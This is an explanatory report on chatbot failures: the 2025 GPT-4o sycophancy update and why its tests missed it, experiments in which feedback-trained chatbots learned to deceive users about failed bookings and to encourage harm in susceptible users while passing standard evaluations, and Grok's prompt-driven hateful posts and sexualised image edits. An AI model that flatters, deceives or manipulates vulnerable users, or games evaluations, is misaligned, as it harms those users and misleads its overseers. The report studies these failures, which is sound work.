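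The flattery was a lasting change because it came from new weights, and it reached people who had done nothing to cause it. OpenAI could reverse the change without retraining because it still had the earlier weights. Sunday's new system prompt was a stopgap meant to reduce the flattery without altering the new weights. OpenAI gave no figures for how well the prompt worked.

### How ratings can make flattery win

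OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that measure things like whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal carries.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

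A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

frank = 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering = 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

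The two scores are equal when 0.8*w* = 0.3, so the flattering answer scores higher once ratings carry more than 37.5% of the weight. At 35%, the frank answer scores 0.66 and the flattering one 0.64, while at 40% the flattering answer is ahead by the same margin. Because training favours the higher-scoring answer over many thousands of prompts, a small change in the weighting can have a large effect on behaviour.

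Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose ratings start with 20% of the weight. One team increases this to 30%, and another makes a change that raises the main signal's score for the flattering answer from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Version | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| More weight on ratings | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| More lenient main signal | 0.72 | 0.66 |
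| Both changes | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The frank answer would win in each team's own test, and only a test of the combined version would reveal the problem. OpenAI tested the combined version before release, but not for sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the real weights, or results from versions trained with one change left out, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Its two explanations differ slightly. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described ratings as a normal part of training, but later described a signal introduced in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in another way.

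### Why the tests passed the update

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions without live users, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a chatbot that harmed well-meaning people by agreeing with them. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy.

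The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. If users gave flattering answers higher ratings, the test would also have favored a flattering model.

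Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI maintained that these testers were more concerned with tone and style, and that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on tests. Employees gave the New York Times a different impression. According to the Khaleej Times' reprint of its investigation, users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising the investigation, reported that managers approved the release anyway to prioritise engagement. On either account, OpenAI gave more weight to its usage figures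 than to its own experts. If the team raised sycophancy by name before the release, the company also knew about the specific problem and overruled the people who had found it.

The update made an existing problem worse. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails in March 2025 from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from March and, as The Decoder noted, also had problems with sycophancy, so the rollback returned users to a milder form of the same problem.

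### New release rules

OpenAI promised on 2 May to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. It would block a release based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try certain updates early. OpenAI had not announced the April update prominently because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it had included too little information about them in its release notes. It promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

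Outsiders can check only some of this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have since described quite small changes, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teasing phrases like "You'll never believe". They also record that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, because automated monitoring had flagged more content than before. OpenAI did so less than a week after the release, but the fault had already reached users. The promise to block bad releases is harder to verify, because the public does not normally hear about updates that OpenAI decides not to release.

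### Experiments on training for user feedback

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to please its users. The researchers started with a small open-weight model from Meta that already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and a second language model decided what ratings those users would give. The researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, then repeated the process on the new version until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

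They used four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
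| Politics | Reveals an opinion in a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although nobody had asked for it and the original model had mostly behaved well. The advice setting is the least realistic. It assumes that simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then gave better ratings, which the researchers call unrealistic. The booking setting doesn't need this assumption, because a real customer who can't see that a booking has failed may well thank the chatbot for making it.

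In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward the chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to use people's descriptions of themselves to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged users who seemed gullible or dependent on it to do harmful things, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

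User ratings can reward a chatbot for exploiting susceptible users, even if they are rare, as long as the model can recognise them. Suppose 1,000 users describe harmful plans, and 20 of them give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, while the other 980 give one only to frankness. A chatbot that is frank with everyone gets 980 thumbs-up ratings, one that encourages everyone gets 20, and one that encourages only those 20 users gets all 1,000. Filters for abusive users who mislabel feedback, such as those Meta tested for BlenderBot 3, would not address this problem, because susceptible users give honest ratings.

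Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when these made up as much as 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot learned to stop lying and instead steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behavior. The chatbot trained with a user group in which 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model, because the test questions rarely contained the cues that set off its harmful replies. Adding safety examples made some models score better on the tests without making them less harmful in the therapy setting.

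These experiments show that A/B tests can miss dangerous advice given to a small minority of users, since the average over all users could still look excellent. They do not show that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people, because the users were simulated and the researchers trained their model on user feedback alone, whereas OpenAI combined ratings with other signals.

### How sycophantic current models are

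A chatbot may agree with a user because the user is right, so agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, therefore compared chatbots' answers with people's. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

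Cheng and colleagues also measured the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who got flattery felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. This experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, so it does not show whether anyone refused to apologise.

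Across the experiments, participants trusted the flattering replies more and rated them as better, which supports OpenAI's suspicion about ratings. Neither using a neutral tone nor labelling the advice as coming from an AI significantly reduced the effect on people's judgement. An operator therefore cannot fix sycophancy just by making its chatbot more neutral in tone.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how often chatbots agree with claims they should correct or question. The researchers, who work at Meta, sent 3,298 messages containing such claims to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus. The share of replies with unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a high rate is avoidable. The models wrongly agreed 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open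 to it.

Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. A profile of someone else made little difference. OpenAI had similarly noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles and messages in this study were artificial, so the percentages do not measure how often people get such replies in everyday use.

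Sycophancy scores also depend heavily on the test. The open model SmolLM3 gave up correct answers under pressure in 42.6% of cases on the SycEval benchmark, but agreed with users' opinions 91.7% of the time on another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that the benchmark varies both when the user objects and how forcefully, which makes the two effects hard to separate. It also cites earlier work in which turning a user's statement into a question substantially changed the result. So a claim that one model is more sycophantic than another is reliable only if it compares their scores on the same test.

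### Whether ratings are the main cause

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running three sycophancy benchmarks, including SycEval, on copies of three open models from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

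Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found only a weak preference for agreement in three public collections of people's choices between replies. In one collection, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected reply in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, the two figures were almost equal. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

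Neither study contradicts OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI claimed only that the new mix of signals had weakened a check on sycophancy, not that ratings had created it. If models usually become sycophantic earlier in training, as Yang and colleagues found, weakening the check could quickly make the sycophancy visible. The public collections may also understate the problem, because someone comparing two replies for a research project has less at stake than someone rating a reply about their own marriage or medication. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, who did judge advice about personal conflicts, clearly favoured flattery.

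Replacing users' ratings with an AI judge would not necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to value qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another AI wrote the scoring instructions, some of which rewarded a model for validating the user's views. The resulting models agreed wrongly 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges valued the opposite qualities. However, the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce this effect, and 20 random ones gave mixed results.

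### What became of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but paying customers protested and it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said some of these customers preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In response, the company made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personable and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. But these settings also let people who want constant approval ask for more of it.

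On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that some of them protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold. Business customers could keep using it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers kept access to some versions for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 version.

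OpenAI still faces legal action over how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable people. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) describes a case brought by a Canadian mother, who alleges that the chatbot encouraged her 24-year-old daughter's suicidal thoughts. The claim that GPT-4o was released without proper testing concerns its original launch, not the April 2025 update. Eight US states have also sued the company, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

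On 12 June 2026, as part of a separate investigation, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). If those records include the testers' messages from April 2025, they could show whether anyone had warned about sycophancy by name before the release.

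## Grok in 2025: changed instructions and hateful posts

xAI's chatbot Grok failed publicly in February, May and July 2025. Each time, xAI blamed a change to the instructions Grok read before replying and said it had not intended the result. xAI says it ended the worst of these failures by deleting a set of instructions, whereas OpenAI had to restore GPT-4o's old weights to undo its April 2025 update.

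### Replies in public threads

xAI introduced Grok in 2023 and built it into X in December 2024, as *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) recounts. People can now call it into public conversations there, and it replies in the same thread. A user tags @grok with a question such as "is this accurate?", and Grok often answers in a post of under 450 characters, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Its context includes earlier posts in the thread, and it can also search the web and other posts on X.

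*Asking Grok* (2026) found that 79.8% of requests to Grok were replies within an existing thread, so strangers supply much of what it reads. More than half of requests asked Grok to verify something or add context. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that Grok's answers appear after a median of 59 seconds, too fast for staff to check each one first. The median reply gets only 44 views, but, as with Tay, any user can screenshot an offensive reply and spread it much further.

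### February: an instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and then asked to see its "thought process". Grok answered that it had instructions to ignore all sources stating that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Chatbots often invent such details about themselves, but xAI confirmed this one. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made the change, thinking it would help. He added that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

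This was an operator change, even though xAI disowned it, because it was made in the system prompt and xAI could undo it by restoring the old text. It was also hard to notice, because a user who got a plausible answer naming other people had no reason to suspect that Grok was ignoring part of the evidence.

Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* preserves a deleted post in which Babuschkin wrote that xAI did not protect its prompts, because users should be able to see what it asked Grok to do. That openness helped users catch the change, but only after it had reached the public, because the employee had made it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation.

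### May: "white genocide" in an answer about baseball

For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered questions on many subjects with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who grew up there, has long promoted this claim, which a South African court and experts have rejected. One user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got a paragraph about attacks on white farmers, with no mention of baseball. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites similar replies to questions about a streaming service's new name and cuts to Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes.

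The people who got these replies had not mentioned South Africa, and their threads had nothing else in common, so no single conversation can have been the cause. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?*, two outside computer scientists pointed to the system prompt. Editing it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output if one doesn't care how the edit affects the rest of the system.

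A chatbot can develop a fixation in other ways. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation. Researchers made it by finding the activity inside the model that represented the bridge and amplifying it. That takes far more work than adding a sentence to a prompt, and Grok's replies began and ended within a day.

xAI confirmed the simpler explanation on Thursday evening. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. The hour led many people to suspect Musk, as Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* notes, but the time of an edit is poor evidence of who made it.

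The new instruction changed Grok's topics more than its conclusions. In the reply about the baseball pitcher, Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" and then cited a court ruling that had dismissed it as imagined. Grok had not simply adopted the claim, but its reply was still misleading because it presented a baseless claim as a matter of real dispute.

In the middle of the same month, Grok also wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. That explanation is harder to accept, because an instruction about one political topic should not affect answers about another. The change might have had this effect if the employee had also told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in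 general, but xAI's statement did not include the wording of the instruction.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It admitted that someone had got around its existing review process. Less than two months later, Grok failed in a way that none of these measures prevented.

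### 8 July

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The following Tuesday, Grok began posting antisemitic abuse. One of the first widely seen examples concerned an account named Cindy Steinberg, which had insulted children killed by floods in Texas and was apparently created to provoke people. Grok condemned the account, then used a stock antisemitic phrase to suggest that the surname explained its behaviour. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews.

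Grok also had its facts wrong. It had linked the account to a woman in a screenshot from a video, but NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* traced what appeared to be the same video to 2021, four years before the floods. The woman seems to have been unconnected to the account.

Far-right users soon noticed the change. In the comments on a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, somebody asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok named Hitler, and in another reply it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a villain in a 1992 video game. According to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

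Other users asked Grok for violent posts about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer who had run for local office as a Democrat. Saeedy (2025) reports in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* that Grok gave advice on breaking into Stancil's home and assaulting him, and used the pattern of his recent posts to estimate when he would be asleep. Stancil said there were hundreds of such posts. Grok's access to X made the harm worse because it let Grok add real details about Stancil to users' violent fantasies.

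### The eleven instructions

xAI published its explanation on 12 July. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated some code that prepared Grok's input. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. At about 3:13 PM they switched off Grok's replies on X, so the old instructions had been live for a little over 16 hours.

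There were eleven of them. Some were harmless, such as the instruction to reply in the language of the post or to make clear when an answer was a guess. Another called Grok "maximally based", internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who objects. xAI blamed three:

- An instruction to tell it like it is, without being "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- An instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language, and to reflect them in the reply.
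- An instruction to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating information from the original post.

None of the changed instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI said they made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its "core values", so it reinforced whatever views users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

Suppose a man complains on X about a noisy neighbour, a stranger replies with an insult about the neighbour's religion, and a third person tags Grok and asks what it thinks. Under ordinary instructions, Grok might suggest talking to the neighbour. If it must reflect the tone of the thread, the insult becomes a guide for its reply. It also has to be engaging and add something new, so it can't just give a bland summary, and the instruction about offending people allows it to go further than the stranger did. Grok's reply then becomes part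 of the thread, so the next time someone tags it, it has two insults to match instead of one.

Bing Chat's hostility had grown in a similar way, as its earlier replies shaped later ones. But a Bing conversation had only one user, while any number of strangers could add to a thread before Grok read it. A user who asked an innocent question at the bottom of a hostile thread could therefore get a hateful answer. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this in a large collection of public conversations from March to October 2025. Toxic replies were rare, and mostly came after a user swore or asked Grok to play a character.

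### How xAI found the three lines

xAI's engineers found the three lines by ablation, which works like the garden shop's method of removing inputs one at a time. They could save the threads that had drawn hateful replies, give them to Grok again with one instruction missing, and count how many replies were still hateful. xAI published no counts, but invented ones show how such a test works. Each row gives the result for the same 1,000 threads.

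| Old instructions included | Hateful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| All eleven | 80 |
| All except the one about language | 80 |
| All except the one about tone | 20 |
| All except the one about offending people | 35 |
| All except the one about replying like a human | 50 |
| All except those last three | 3 |

The instruction about language makes no difference, so the engineers can rule it out. Removing the others one at a time prevents 60, 45 and 30 hateful replies. These add up to 135, more than the 78 that all eleven instructions caused together, because many of the replies needed two or three of the instructions at once. It therefore makes no sense to assign each instruction a share of the total.

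Deleting instructions one at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two instructions were enough to make Grok copy a thread's tone, deleting only one would change nothing, and both would seem harmless. Engineers can check for this by deleting instructions in pairs, which takes 55 more tests for eleven instructions. xAI mentioned "multiple ablations and experiments", so it may have run tests like these.

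### The instruction that everyone could see

Until xAI published its account, most people blamed a different sentence, which xAI had added to Grok's public system prompt over the weekend before the posts. In it, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was good evidence for them. xAI had also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) linked these changes to an apparent shift to the right in Grok's answers about US politics.

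xAI deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims that same day, close to the time it shut Grok down. Outsiders therefore could not tell which removal had stopped the abuse. The timing of the outbreak fits the old instructions better, because the public one had been in place since about Sunday and the worst posts came on Tuesday. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, also found the public instruction in the prompt of the next model, Grok 4, on 11 July. If that sentence alone had been enough to cause the outbreak, Grok 4 should have praised Hitler just as freely, although in private chats it had no hostile threads to copy. xAI soon gave the X version a similar instruction again, this time requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder reported.

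The public instructions affected Grok's political answers. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had published on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it ran with the May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

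FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. An operator can thus shift a chatbot's politics with a few sentences of instructions, but not always in the intended direction.

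xAI's two sets of instructions had different histories. It added the public ones on purpose, and says that it activated the old ones by accident. But somebody at xAI had once written those too, and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" expresses much the same wish as the sentence the company added in public. The accident lay in when the old instructions took effect, and the company had chosen what they said.

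### Whether the model was at fault

xAI stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". In August its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote to members of the House of Representatives that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple". According to Jewish Insider, Lim said that it had involved no changes to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

Grok's weights probably did not change on the night of 7 July. xAI said that no other service using Grok was affected. Gold confirms in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that people could still talk to Grok in a private tab after xAI froze its public account. xAI probably would not have left the tab running if Grok had been praising Hitler there too. Retraining also would not explain why the hateful posts stopped once xAI removed the old instructions and brought Grok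 back.

The model may still have played a part. The other services never received the eleven instructions, so their good behaviour shows only that Grok needed the instructions to misbehave, not that another model would have responded to them in the same way. Many people could agree to write like a human and match the tone of a conversation without praising Hitler, and a well-trained model should ideally do the same.

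Engadget reported that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted, which is a particular problem for xAI's explanation. Copying the tone of a thread can explain why Grok was angry with the Steinberg account, but not why it attacked Jews, unless someone in the thread had already done so. However, "unprompted" may mean only that the person who tagged Grok had not asked for hatred, even though others earlier in the thread had expressed it. For most of the posts, the published excerpts are too short to show whether this happened.

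Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who once worked at Twitter, doubted that a system prompt fully explained the posts and thought a change in training was more likely. He said this before xAI revealed the old instructions, and a change in training fits poorly with an outbreak that lasted 16 hours on one service. But he also argued that developers should prevent hate speech through training, or at least run a separate program to detect it. He said that relying on a single prompt to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. xAI appeared to concede part of this on 8 July, when it announced a ban on hate speech before Grok posts.

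Grok's training may have made it easier to push toward hateful posts. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a school for journalists, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, where conspiracy theories are common. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training, and their replies included falsehoods about vaccines and second-hand smoke. There is no evidence that Grok had been trained on these replies by July. Other companies' models shared the weakness. Earlier that year, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, had found antisemitic bias in models from Meta and Google.

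Musk also partly blamed the model. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too eager to please and "too compliant to user prompts", a tendency that depends largely on a model's training. Three days later he blamed the foundation model.

xAI could test its claim by changing the model instead of the instructions. It would give the same threads and the same eleven lines to several models, including other companies' and an earlier version of Grok. If they all turned hateful, the instructions would deserve most of the blame. If only the version of Grok in use that July did, its training would. xAI's ablations cannot answer this question, because they compared different instructions on one system.

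### Grok 4 and its surname

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the shutdown, as it had already planned. Users who asked the new model for its surname sometimes got the answer "MechaHitler". In a statement of 15 July, which Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname and so searched the internet for one, where it found the viral meme about its predecessor.

Deleting the old instructions could not prevent this, because the July posts now existed as news stories, jokes and screenshots. A failure in one product had affected another through the web, rather than through the weights or the system prompt. Bing Chat had apparently found reports about itself in a similar way, but the Grok case is much clearer because of xAI's statement.

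Grok 4 also searched for opinions before answering some questions. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. It considered 29 of Musk's posts and answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*. Willison saw the same behaviour on the first attempt. When another user tested it, Grok 4 instead looked up Grok's earlier statements and answered "Palestine". So its answer to a question about its values could depend on whose opinions it happened to look up.

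Willison found nothing in Grok 4's system prompt or search tool instructions that told it to consult Musk. His best guess was that the model used Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. The effect of rewording the question supports this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, the model searched more widely and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company.

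xAI first dealt with both problems through the prompt. It told Grok 4 to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about its identity, it told Grok 4 not to trust outside sources and to avoid searching, and later added "even when asked". But according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it also noted in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Here, unlike in its account of 8 July, xAI accepted that the instructions were only a patch for a fault in the model.

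### Official reactions

Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, according to NPR. The ADL had defended Musk earlier in the year when other Jewish organisations criticised him, but it called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on 9 July but did not say whether Grok was the reason.

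Members of the US Congress from both parties signed a letter to Musk, announced on 11 July in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2025). They asked what had changed in Grok, and why people should not conclude that its posts reflected biases in its training data and weights. xAI replied in August with Lim's letter. Tom Suozzi, one of the Democrats who had led the effort, welcomed the reply's thoroughness.

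Another group of House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, which had announced a $200 million contract with xAI days after the posts. They asked whether Musk could alter the military's version of Grok on his own. Their concern applies even if xAI's account is correct, because if a few forgotten lines could change Grok's behaviour overnight, someone with access to its instructions could change it deliberately.

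### What published prompts can reveal

After July, xAI deleted the old instructions, added checks before release and improved its monitoring. It also replayed the problem threads to confirm that Grok now handled them properly. It had already claimed to test new models thoroughly, first alone and then as part of the complete @grok system, with its system prompt and a range of simulated X users. In its account, xAI does not say whether the code update of 7 July went through the same tests. Either the tests missed the problem, or xAI was testing new models more carefully than changes to their instructions.

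The measures xAI promised in May had not worked well either. Despite the promised round-the-clock monitoring, Grok stayed online until mid-afternoon, hours after staff first saw bad replies. In their letter of 21 July, members of Congress asked which of the promised checks xAI had put in place, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office.

Publishing the system prompts let reporters notice the instruction about politically incorrect claims within days and gave the New York Times the dated versions it needed for its tests. *Don't Change My View* (2025) also used a published prompt as a neutral starting point for measuring political bias.

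Willison found that the instruction to tell it like it is, which xAI blamed for the July posts, did not appear anywhere in the published history of Grok's prompts. xAI updated the published prompts by hand, while Grok's input came from code that could add other text. Anyone who relied on the published prompt on 8 July would have blamed the wrong sentence. Willison suggested xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. That would still miss text added elsewhere, unless xAI recorded the complete instructions the model received.

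Grok changed again later that year. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far Grok 4 endorsed an example of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, its scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, although scores through the API still averaged about 25. xAI had announced no new version. On 7 November, Musk shared a post that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the company published no documentation of the change.

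## Grok in 2026: harmful replies on request, and how common they are

Many people who received hateful or irrelevant replies from Grok in 2025 had not asked for them. In three later episodes, between December 2025 and August 2026, users asked Grok for something harmful and it complied. They made these requests through its image editor in one episode, ordinary text messages in another, and the text of their own profiles in the last.

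### Sexualised edits of real people's photographs

In December 2025 xAI let Grok edit images on X. A user could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to change the person's clothes, and Grok posted the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people, some of them minors, in the following weeks. On 7 January Bloomberg (2026) reported that Grok was producing thousands of undressed images an hour. At 6,000 an hour, Grok would produce about a million in a week, so the two estimates are compatible.

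To make and share such a picture, a person used to have to find a suitable program, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. With Grok, they could create and publish it with one public post, often using a photograph already on X.

Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. Masnick and Bode, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, report that he asked Grok to put his head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect". After reports that people were doing the same to photographs of children, he warned that anyone who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences".

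On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, which AP News (2026) linked to a global backlash. On 14 January, it announced technical restrictions meant to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. An audit of 43 incidents, which *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites, argued that the paid tier earned money from the feature without dealing with the risk. It also found that users got past the safeguards with substitute words.

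The abuse continued after the restrictions. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, researchers at Delft University of Technology recorded about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. One researcher checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share is 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

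The confirmed cases came from 839 users. The nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases, about 34 each in five weeks, which X could have prevented by suspending their accounts. But 669 users had only one confirmed case each, together making up 44% of the total, and X would have missed these if it had looked only for repeat offenders.

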